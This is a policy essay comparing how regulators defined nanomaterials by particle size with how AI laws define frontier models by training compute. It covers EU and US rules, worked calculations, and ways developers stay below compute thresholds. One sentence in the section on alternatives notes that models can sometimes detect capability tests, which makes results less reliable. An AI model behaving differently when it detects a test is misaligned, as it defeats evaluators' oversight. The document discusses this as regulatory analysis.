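EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) explains that the agency tells molecules apart by their atoms, the bonds between the atoms and their arrangement in space. Graphite and diamond are therefore different substances, although both are pure carbon. So are anatase and brookite, two crystal forms of titanium dioxide. But a speck of anatase 10 nanometres wide is the same substance as a grain large enough to see, because EPA treats a particle as a collection of molecules, not a single molecule.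 EPA accepted that a chemical's form could affect its risk, but not that changing its particle size could make it a new chemical.

Molecular identity affected whether manufacturers had to notify EPA before making a nanomaterial. Carbon nanotubes have no larger counterpart with the same molecular identity, so a company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it started making them, unless its nanotubes were already on EPA's inventory or an exemption applied. A company could start making nanoscale titanium dioxide immediately, without notifying EPA, because titanium dioxide was on the inventory, even if no one had ever told EPA about a nanoscale version.

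EPA reviewed even new chemicals only once. When manufacture begins, EPA adds the substance to the inventory, and the entry covers every particle size. If one company notified EPA about a coarse powder, another could later make the same substance at 20 nanometres, and it would count as an existing chemical. EPA also lacked agreed conventions for naming some of the new nanoscale substances, and it warned that their interim names, and even their inventory status, might change.

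J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official, called the agency's practice inadequate. In analytica-world's *Are nanoscale materials new or existing chemical substances*, he complains that EPA was "not even able to identify which substances are nanomaterials", much less determine whether they were hazardous. He wanted EPA to use a different power, which lets it demand notice before a company puts an existing chemical to a significant new use. EPA's reading of the statute was still reasonable, because the words "molecular identity" give little basis for considering size.

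### Europe draws a line at 100 nanometres

The EU defined nanomaterials by particle size, regardless of hazard. In April 2009 the European Parliament called for a science-based definition in EU law, and the European Commission issued one in its *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial*. Under this definition, a material is a nanomaterial if it contains particles and at least 50% of them, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more external dimensions. A carbon nanotube thousands of nanometres long qualifies because of its width. The material can be natural, manufactured or an accidental by-product.

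Small particles often stick together. The Commission called a loosely attached cluster an agglomerate and a strongly bound or fused one an aggregate. It counted the particles in both kinds of cluster individually, because clustered particles may behave like free ones and may come loose during the material's life.

The Commission acknowledged that its numbers had little scientific basis. Its scientific committee had advised that 100 nanometres was a common convention and that no evidence showed it was the right limit. The committee had suggested a threshold of 0.15% for the share of nanoscale particles, which is roughly the part of a bell curve more than three standard deviations below the average. A powder with an average particle size of 250 nanometres and a standard deviation of 50 would have been a borderline case, because 100 nanometres is three standard deviations below its average.

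The Commission rejected a threshold of 0.15% because it would have covered too many materials, and settled on 50%. Its *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) describes the 50% threshold as a convention that names a material after its majority component. The Joint Research Centre (2010), the Commission's science service, had already said that adopting any definition would involve policy choices and therefore political decisions.

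### Counting particles or weighing them

Suppose a powder contains equal numbers of spheres 50 and 500 nanometres across, all of the same substance. Half the particles are smaller than 100 nanometres, so the powder is a nanomaterial. But the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its diameter, so each large sphere weighs 1,000 times as much as a small one, and the small spheres make up only about 0.1% of the powder's weight.

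If the manufacturer adds a few large spheres, so that there are 101 for every 100 small ones, the nanoscale share falls to 49.8%. The powder then no longer counts as a nanomaterial, even though its composition by weight has hardly changed.

The Commission still had a good reason to count particles rather than weigh them, because small particles add little weight even when there are many of them. A particle one millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nanometres. If the threshold were 50% by weight, a few coarse grains could exclude almost any powder from the definition.

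Particles are much easier to weigh than to count. Counting them often requires an electron microscope, which not every laboratory has, and someone must find the smallest dimension of each irregular shape in the image. Many common instruments instead measure a signal from a whole sample at once, for example by shining light through particles suspended in a liquid. In the powder above, the large spheres would dominate that signal. Laboratories can convert the signal into a particle count, but for most such instruments the conversion is reliable only if the particles have a regular shape and are nearly the same size. The conversion may also require optical properties that scientists usually know only for the bulk material.

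Clusters add to the difficulty because these instruments register each one as a single large particle. The laboratory first has to separate the particles completely, which may be impossible if they have fused. Chemistry World's *Report concludes that companies will need lots of methods to define nanomaterials* notes that different methods give different sizes for the same particles and that no single method is enough. Two competent laboratories can therefore disagree about whether a borderline powder is a nanomaterial. Laboratories also need samples of known particle size to check their instruments against. In June 2025, almost 14 years after the definition, the Joint Research Centre (2025) was still adding to these, announcing certified samples of titanium dioxide and barium sulfate.

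The 2011 definition offered a shortcut based on surface area. By the 6/L formula, cubes or spheres 100 nanometres wide have 60 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, so a law could treat any material above that figure as a nanomaterial without counting particles. However, pores inside large particles also add surface, and a mixture that meets the definition by number can fall well below 60. The powder in the example has only about 12. None of the EU laws that borrowed the definition adopted the shortcut.

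### The 2022 revision

The Commission was supposed to review the definition by December 2014 but did not finish until June 2022. The new version keeps the size range and the 50% threshold and clarifies much of the rest. It also reverses the surface-area test, so that companies can now cheaply rule out coarse powders. A material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, which corresponds to particles one micrometre wide, cannot be a nanomaterial.

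Other changes dealt with wording. The 2011 text covered a material "containing" particles, but the Dutch and Danish translations used narrower words, closer to "consisting of". The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) adopted "consist of" to make clear that a liquid with a few stray particles does not qualify. It also limited the definition to solid particles, because droplets and bubbles change shape too easily to have a fixed size.

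The 2011 definition was particularly inconsistent about fullerenes. It named them as nanomaterials if they were smaller than 1 nanometre, but the Commission advised that single molecules were not particles, so on a strict reading only the smallest fullerenes were nanomaterials. The new version excludes single molecules and replaces the list of named carbon materials with a rule that includes rods and plates thinner than 1 nanometre, whatever they are made of.

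The most disputed change was that laws could no longer lower the threshold. The 2011 text had let them set it anywhere between 1% and 50% if concerns about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness justified this. No EU law had done so, though France wrote the option into the decree for its national register. The Commission removed the option so that a material would have the same status under every law. In a 2021 consultation, campaign groups objected most strongly to this change. The Commission replied that regulators could still act on a material with fewer small particles, even if it did not count as a nanomaterial. But France's food and environmental safety agency called the new definition too restrictive and warned that it could weaken the protection of health and the environment (ANSES, 2023).

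### Why the firm made it small

The United States took a different approach from Europe when it made reporting compulsory. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) covers solids in which particles of 1 to 100 nanometres make up at least 1% of the weight, but only if a firm makes or processes them to have "unique and novel properties". These are properties that depend on size and are a reason for making the substance in that form. Gold particles that a firm makes small so that they look red would qualify, but a pigment that happens to contain some fine particles would not if the firm gained nothing new from their size.

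Several companies and trade groups objected that the Toxic Substances Control Act applies to substances, which are defined by molecular identity, and not to their physical forms. EPA answered that the law lets it demand any report it "may reasonably require", and that it needed to know whether nanoscale forms behaved differently. It still did not treat a new form of a substance as a new chemical. A firm was supposed to report the form 135 days before production if it had planned that far ahead, but it could start without waiting for EPA's response.

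EPA took its 1% cut-off from the workplace rules for labelling hazardous chemicals, after an earlier draft had used 10%. It acknowledged that very large particles can distort a measurement by weight, but chose weight because it was the most widely used method and so more data would be available. It also decided not to look inside clusters wider than 100 nanometres. As a result, the European and American size tests can give opposite answers for the same powder:

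| Powder | EU: nanoscale share by number | US: nanoscale share by weight | Passes EU size test? | Passes US size test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of 50 nm and 500 nm spheres | 50% | 0.1% | Yes | No |
| 40% spheres of 90 nm, 60% spheres of 110 nm | 40% | 27% | No | Yes |
| 20 nm particles fused into 300 nm aggregates | 100% | 0% | Yes | No |

The two rows in which the definitions disagree about spheres do not depend on unusual ingredients. In a powder of 50 and 500 nanometre spheres, the small ones reach 1% of the weight only if they outnumber the large ones by more than ten to one.

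The American rule goes further than the European definition in distinguishing versions of the same chemical, which EPA calls discrete forms. A version counts as a discrete form if it has a different coating or if its shape was deliberately changed. Otherwise, it must meet three conditions: the firm altered its process to change the particles' size or properties, the average size shifted by more than seven times the standard deviation of the measurements, and the particles' surface area, surface charge, surface reactivity or stability in suspension shifted by an equally large margin.

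EPA gives the example of a powder with 50 square metres of surface per gram and a standard deviation of 5. Seven standard deviations is 35, so a new version would have to reach about 85 square metres per gram to count as different by this measure. EPA set the threshold high to avoid a separate report for every slightly different batch. Shape was harder to define. Commenters asked how a manufacturer should tell a rod from a needle, a wire or a fibre. EPA replied that random or natural variation did not count, but it did not say where one shape ended and the next began.

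A test of purpose means regulators don't have to pursue every conventional powder, but it relies heavily on what firms know and are willing to admit. Although inspectors can count particles under a microscope, they need a company's records to establish why it made them small. A company that buys a powder to use in its own products must take reasonable steps to find out whether the rule applies, such as asking the supplier, but it does not have to measure the particles if it still cannot tell. The European Commission had avoided using the idea of a "novel property" because it could be hard to enforce and its meaning could change over time.

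### Should regulators have defined nanomaterials at all?

Andrew Maynard, whose comparison of nanotechnology with AI appeared earlier, strongly supported a regulatory definition in about 2006. By April 2011 he had turned against the idea, and he gave his reasons in Nanowerk's *Why we don't need a regulatory definition for nanomaterials* (2011). He argued that particle size affects harm, but that it starts to matter at tens of micrometres, where particles become small enough to enter organisms, and that its effects vary with scale. Research had found no general rule specific to the nanoscale. A definition would therefore group materials by a feature with no direct relevance to risk, and producers and consumers could not assume that regulation followed the evidence.

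Maynard made the case to a wider audience in July, in a Nature article titled "Don't define nanomaterials". Bergeson (2011), in *JRC-IHCP Argues for Definition of Engineered Nanomaterials*, reports that he proposed instead a list of nine or ten attributes, including size and surface area, with values that would trigger action.

Hermann Stamm, a scientist at the Joint Research Centre, replied in Nature the following month that a definition was "urgently needed". He conceded that nanomaterials differ widely but argued that size was the best basis for a broad definition. The aim was to identify a class of materials for attention, "whether they are benign or hazardous", as his letter is quoted in NANOTEC's *Risk Factors*. The Commission later said that a law needs a test with a yes-or-no answer. It thought that defining nanomaterials by their hazard would be self-defeating, because the main purpose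 of special rules for them was to find out their risks.

Maynard was right about the science, and the Commission conceded most of it in its own text. But in 2011 nobody could have filled in the list of attributes. To set a trigger value for surface charge, for example, regulators would have had to know how surface charge related to harm across many materials, and laboratories, which were already struggling to measure size, would have had to measure charge consistently.

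EPA found it hard to sort materials by how much was known about them. It proposed to exempt zinc oxide and nanoclays from its 2017 rule because it considered them well characterised. Companies then asked for the same treatment for carbon black, silica, titanium dioxide, nanosilver and nanocellulose. EPA concluded on review that it had given the evidence on zinc oxide and nanoclays too much weight, and it exempted none of these materials.

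A size threshold is therefore easier to justify in rules that require information, where including a harmless material means some paperwork for its maker, than in a restriction, which would remove safe products from sale because of their size. Legislators later accepted much the same trade-off for AI when they chose training compute as a legal test.

### What the line catches and what it misses

Most industry groups that answered a Commission survey in 2013 complained that the definition would cover materials that firms had sold for many years and generally considered safe. Many ordinary insoluble powders contain very fine particles that may make up most of the powder by number but almost none by weight. The Commission replied that a long record of safe use is evidence about risk, which the definition was not meant to assess.

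Nanomaterials can differ greatly in hazard. In Poland's experiment, long nanotubes inflamed mice and short and tangled ones did not, but all are nanomaterials because they are less than 100 nanometres wide. The definition does not include length or stiffness, the properties that toxicologists suspected most.

Some materials with nanoscale features fall outside the definition. Engineered capsules for carrying drugs and other substances are often larger than 100 nanometres. Porous solids, coatings and composites can have nanoscale structure inside them or on their surfaces, and some could release nanoparticles as they break down. The Commission considered including them but found no workable test, since almost every solid has some nanoscale texture on its surface. It also left out droplets and micelles, which are clusters of soap-like molecules, for similar practical reasons.

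Other authorities set different limits. The US Food and Drug Administration considers products up to 1,000 nanometres if firms engineer them to have effects that depend on size. Australia's working definition for industrial chemicals sets the threshold at 10% of particles by number, and Swiss guidelines set it at 1%. *Comparative assessment of nanomaterial definitions and safety evaluation considerations* (Boverhof, 2015) found that governments' definitions differed in their size limits and other respects. Anyone comparing the number of nanomaterials in two countries first has to check how each country defines them.

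### Three EU laws, three definitions

The Commission wanted a material to have the same status throughout EU law, but in 2026 its status still depends on which law applies. REACH uses the 2011 definition for nanoforms, with the 50% threshold. The cosmetics law covers deliberately made materials that are insoluble or persist in the body, and it includes internal structures as well as external dimensions. The food law covers "engineered" nanomaterials and has no percentage threshold, so an ingredient counts as "nano" once it is shown to contain nanoparticles, according to ANSES.

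A company might have to describe the same product differently under different regulations. If it engineers an insoluble powder so that 30% of the particles are nanoscale, the powder is not a nanoform under REACH. The food and cosmetics definitions don't specify a percentage, so the powder would probably be an engineered nanomaterial as a food ingredient and could also count as a nanomaterial in a face cream.

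These differences persisted partly because the review of the 2011 definition was delayed. Officials responsible for food and cosmetics had been considering how to align their definitions with it, but when the review began in 2014 they decided to wait for the result, which took eight years. The Commission then tried to align the food definition, but the OECD records that the European Parliament did not approve the change. Adopting the 50% threshold would have removed some ingredients from the category, including the powder in the example. In mid-2025 the Commission was still considering whether to align the cosmetics definition, as part of a wider rewrite of the cosmetics law.

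The Commission intended to update the definition of a nanoform in REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, through a general revision that it then planned to propose in December 2025. It also wanted to make it easier for companies to register similar nanoforms as a group and to clarify what was expected of firms that use nanomaterials made by others. It abandoned the revision in April 2026, so it can no longer make these changes that way. It could try instead to update the definition by amending REACH's technical annexes, which is how it first added nanoforms to the law in 2018. Until the definition is updated, REACH will keep using one that the Commission replaced in 2022.

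## Do computing thresholds define frontier AI any better?

Nobody had a test for dangerous AI that a court could apply, so legislators chose a proxy for danger that developers can count, the number of calculations used to train a model ("training compute"). Particle size had served the same purpose in nanotechnology regulation. Larger models trained on more data have generally been more capable, and increasing either model size or data takes more computation.

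*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. It points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sorts developers into separate groups.

### The lines in force

Laws express compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The lower of the EU's two thresholds, 10²³ FLOP, comes from guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. The Commission had first proposed 10²², according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A model above 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model with a narrow purpose, such as transcribing speech, does not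 count as general-purpose, however much computation went into it.

The AI Act itself sets the upper threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Beyond Training* (2026) still gave that figure in September 2026. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do, and that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

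California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. It originally identified large developers by their spending on compute, but legislators replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

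### Working out a model's compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies by every parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

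Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Law | Line (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | In force | Above, by a factor of 380 |
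| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | In force | Above, by a factor of 3.8 |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | In force | Below, at 38% of the line |
| New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | From 1 January 2027 | Below, at 38% of the line |

The same model therefore falls within the EU's most heavily regulated class but outside California's definition. The formula covers only the main training run. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that both states also count later fine-tuning, so a developer has to add the computing used for that to the total.

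Outsiders can rarely do this calculation, because most developers of commercial models don't publish the inputs. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) had to use third-party estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2.2 × 10²⁵) and Google's Gemini 1.5 (5.0 × 10²⁵).

### The case for counting compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips and the money. The EU takes advantage of this. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the upper threshold or learning that they will, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A capability test couldn't warn a regulator that early, because there is no model to test before training.

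Large training runs are also hard to hide. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even a cluster of that size would take 12 days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and about a month at 40% of full speed, which is more typical of real training.

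But a regulator who can see a data centre still doesn't know what its owner is training there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments rely on the figures developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them or to detect undisclosed training runs.

Computing thresholds also appeal because they affect few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the industry as a whole is small. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, experts put the cost of a run at California's threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, which is more than an early-stage start-up can afford. At the same price per calculation, a run at the EU's upper threshold would cost a tenth as much, which a well-funded start-up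 could afford.

### How many models are above the lines?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and that two exceeded 10²⁶. To forecast later numbers, Kumar and Manning projected the total computation used for AI worldwide, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They expected 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with a median of 81.

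Some of these models would not be regulated, for example because they are sold only in China. But the database behind the forecast includes only notable models, so it misses some smaller ones.

If the numbers have grown at a steady percentage rate towards those medians, about 60 models would be above 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 and about ten above 10²⁶. These are interpolated estimates, and the companies' own statements from 2026 do not settle how many models exceed each threshold. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, associates the leading models with about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic, however, disclosed in December 2026 that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases "considerably less".

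*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the disclosed figure includes the later stages of training. A reply quotes McCandlish as saying that the figure covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities". The largest models may have used more computing. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most of the year's models from one of the leading developers apparently don't meet the definition.

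### Capable models below the line

The most basic reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, better model designs and more efficient algorithms among them. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, is an early example. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of Llama's total and a third of the EU's upper threshold, yet DeepSeek reported better results than Llama's on most benchmarks.

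Suppose that the compute needed for some dangerous capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the first model to have it took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could reproduce it with compute at California's threshold after one year and at the EU's upper threshold after about three. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts their doubling time at about six months, so the tenfold gap between the two thresholds represents only about 20 months of growth.

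A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models as developers train on a larger scale, while also missing more and more models with capabilities that once required a frontier training run. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

**Distillation** is a more direct way to stay below the line. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large one, so the student gets some of the benefit of the computation used to train the large model. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on five trillion tokens takes only about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of California's line, even if the large model was far above it. New York's original text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended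 law's definition of a frontier model, as given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), contains only the 10²⁶ test.

The thresholds don't count computation at the time of use, although developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so a thousand attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, would take about 8 × 10¹⁹. That is about 1/470,000 of the computation used to train it, so a user could easily afford it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the original focus on the first stage of training a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, because later training and computation at the time of use now matter relatively more. SB 53 does count later training. *Beyond Training* looked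 for a regime that attaches duties to computation at the time of use and found none.

According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission normally considers a company responsible for a model it has modified, for example by fine-tuning, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it, more than enough to train a systemic-risk model from scratch, and still stay below the one-third threshold. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still act if a modification that took little compute made a model much more dangerous.

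California and New York count the computing used for both the original training and the fine-tuning, so any model fine-tuned from one above 10²⁶ operations is also above the threshold. But a small company that fine-tunes such a model is exempt from most of the duties under the revenue test.

Agents built from several models present a similar difficulty, because the laws measure each model separately. If a system combines three models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, every model falls below California's threshold, though their total training compute exceeds it. New York does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only builds applications on other companies' models. EU duties are unlikely to extend to companies that add software around a model to make it more capable, because such software takes almost no training compute and so would not meet the one-third test. Kumar and Manning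 thought in April 2025 that the duties might extend to these companies.

### What the alternatives would cost

Testing what models can do would track danger more closely than measuring compute. In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) summarised a proposed ballot measure under which a state commission would define a capability threshold and regulate companies above it that also met criteria for scale. The commission would need to agree on tests, hire people who could run them, and repeat them as models and tests changed. The results could also be less reliable because models can sometimes detect a test. If a law applied only to models that had failed a test, someone would first have to decide which of the many models on the market to examine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* sensibly recommends using compute as a first filter and then examining the capabilities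 of the models it catches.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure that falls between compute and capability. It scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower score is better. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss would reflect the efficiency gains that compute misses, and developers already measure it. However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A regulator would also have to make every company measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of its training data.

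Rules based on the developer are much cheaper to apply. A revenue test costs a regulator almost nothing because companies already keep accounts, and it protects small firms. It also answers much of Sacks's objection to a federal bill that he attributes to Anthropic, which sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵. Sacks says that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026), and that large companies could bear the cost more easily than small ones. Kumar and Manning's forecast supports him on the number of models. But a law that combined a low compute threshold with a revenue test could cover large developers' models that use less compute without burdening start-ups.

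A revenue test can miss a laboratory that raises billions of dollars and trains a very capable model before it sells anything. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* tried to cover such companies by also considering their valuation, the capital they had raised, their research spending and their number of employees. These are harder to establish for a private company than revenue is. California's vetoed bill of 2024, SB 1047, instead used the cost of training, with a threshold of $100 million. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more FLOP, so it keeps up with the frontier but also exempts models that it would once have covered.

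A threshold could also be set to move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator could plan for. But to apply the rule, officials would have to know how much compute the largest run used, which its developer may want to keep secret. The rule would also stop covering a model as soon as somebody trained another with more than ten times its compute, even if the older model was no safer than before.

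### Compute and the nanometre

Compute is easier to measure than particle size for the company being regulated, but not for anyone else. A developer can work out how much compute it used from its own records, without the microscopes and disputed methods that nanomaterials require. An inspector can check a powder manufacturer's claims by buying the powder and measuring its particles, but cannot work out from a finished model alone how long its developer trained it.

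Compute is also a better guide to danger than particle size, at least for a while. Toxicologists found no general rule linking the nanoscale to harm, whereas among similar models of the same period, more training has usually meant more capability. But capability is not the same as danger, as the exemption for narrow models shows. A model designed only for biology could be hazardous with very little compute, just as the nanometre threshold covers harmless powders and leaves out some larger engineered particles that may be harmful. *California SB 53* (2025) includes the Legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law.

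The largest difference between the two thresholds is how quickly they become outdated. A silver particle 50 nanometres wide behaves today as it did in 2011, so the European definition was no worse a guide to hazard after 11 years than when the Commission adopted it. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 can be far more capable than one trained with the same amount of compute in 2023. The compute threshold was initially the better proxy, but it needs regular updating to remain so.

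Here the EU is better prepared for AI than it was for nanomaterials. The Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold without rewriting the Act, and it can deal with individual models in the meantime. An early version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general a similar power over which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must instead review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

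California may soon depend less on computing thresholds. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies. Covering every company would remove the incentive to stay just below a threshold, but the state would have to supervise many more firms or decide which to check first. The recommendations are not yet law, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work on them with the Legislature in January.

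## Did compulsory reporting of nanomaterials work?

Governments that made reporting compulsory received very different numbers of reports. The American rule had produced 90 notifications by May 2025, almost eight years after it took effect, while France's register collects nearly 10,000 declarations a year. Some of the difference comes from who has to report and how often, so we can't meaningfully compare the totals without knowing what each one includes.

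### Seven years to write a rule

EPA opened a public file on a compulsory rule in 2010, the year its voluntary programme closed. It proposed the rule in 2015 and issued the final version in January 2017. In *At last*, Denison and McCormick attribute the delay to opposition at every step from industry and other parts of the federal government. They worked for EDF, which had campaigned for the rule, but the industry's opposition is easy to confirm because it continued after the rule was final.

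EPA postponed the rule's effective date from 12 May to 14 August 2017 so that it could write guidance. Four days before the new date, six trade groups asked EPA to wait until six months after the final guidance came out. They complained in *Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule* (2017) that the draft guidance did not explain how to characterise a change in surface area, or whether the rule's threshold of 1% by weight included nanoscale particles that a firm had produced unintentionally. EPA did not extend the delay, and firms had a year from August to report the materials they already made.

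One of the six, the Nanotechnology Coalition, had objected more strongly in May. It argued that the threat of daily penalties for late reports turned the 135 days' notice for new forms of a substance into a temporary ban on production. It also said that EPA's estimate of 140 hours per report left out the cost of finding out whether a firm had to report, which could be tens of thousands of dollars per material. A company might sell the same carbon nanotube in lengths of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 nanometres, and would have to decide whether each one differed enough to count as a separate form.

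The complaint about cost is partly justified. The rule did not require new tests, but a firm that skipped them might not know whether it was breaking the law. The cheapest way to resolve that uncertainty was to assume that the rule did not apply.

### What firms had to report

The rule requires companies that make, import or process a nanoscale material to report once for each material. According to EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, the form covers dozens of physical properties, the uses of the material, the amount made for each use, and any measurements of workers' exposure. Companies must also explain why they chose their protective equipment and submit any health or environmental studies they hold.

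Several exemptions narrow the rule. A company that has filed a new-chemical notice for a nanomaterial since 1 January 2005 does not have to report it again, and some small manufacturers do not have to report at all. EPA also exempted nanoscale films that form on a surface. Denison and McCormick objected that these films can erode and release particles, and that EPA would miss anything a company had learned about a material since filing its notice.

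### Ninety notifications

EPA received two notifications in the year to May 2024, both for metal oxides, which brought the total to 89 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on U.S. Developments*). The following year it received one, for a multi-walled carbon nanotube. That brought the total to 90, most of them for metals or metal oxides (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*).

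EPA had expected far more. American agencies must estimate the paperwork before they collect information from the public, and EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* (2020) records estimates of 1,043 reports a year in the first approval and 285 in the renewal. EPA calls the 285 "respondents" in the summary of its supporting statement, but the tables show 285 expected reports from 364 companies: 165 manufacturers filing 86 reports a year between them, and 199 processors, different ones each year, filing one each.

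The first estimate has no such breakdown, but it allows about 141 hours per response, the same as for a full report. EPA estimates the cost for that period at $34 million, which fits three years of responses at that rate rather than one. The first approval therefore implied about 3,100 reports over three years, and the renewal added 855 over the next three. By May 2023, EPA had received 87 reports, about 2% of the expected total.

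EPA's forecast may have been wrong, so the 2% is not a compliance rate. In 2020 EPA was still assuming that 165 manufacturers had reported and would keep doing so, although it cannot have received more than 87 reports of any kind by then. Even so, the total of 90 in eight years of compulsory reporting is low compared with the voluntary programme. Under that programme, firms reported 123 materials in less than a year, or about 65 without the research materials from one company.

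### Could so few reports be right?

EPA points out that firms do not have to report materials they have already notified as new chemicals, or materials without unique or novel properties. The first exemption explains only a little of the shortfall. EPA has received almost 300 new-chemical notices for nanomaterials since 2005. Even if every one had also led to a report under the 2017 rule, the total would be only about a tenth of the forecast, and EPA knew about the exemption when it made the forecast. The exemption also applies only to the company that filed the notice. The Nanotechnology Coalition complained that all of that company's customers who processed the material would still have to report it, yet few can have done so.

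The rule's definition is a better explanation. Silica and carbon black make up about 95% by weight of the nanomaterials produced in France. Both consist mostly of tiny particles fused into clusters, many wider than 100 nanometres, and the American rule does not count the particles inside such clusters. Firms have also sold both materials for decades and might reasonably say nothing about them is novel. Much of what counts as a nanomaterial in Europe is therefore outside the American rule.

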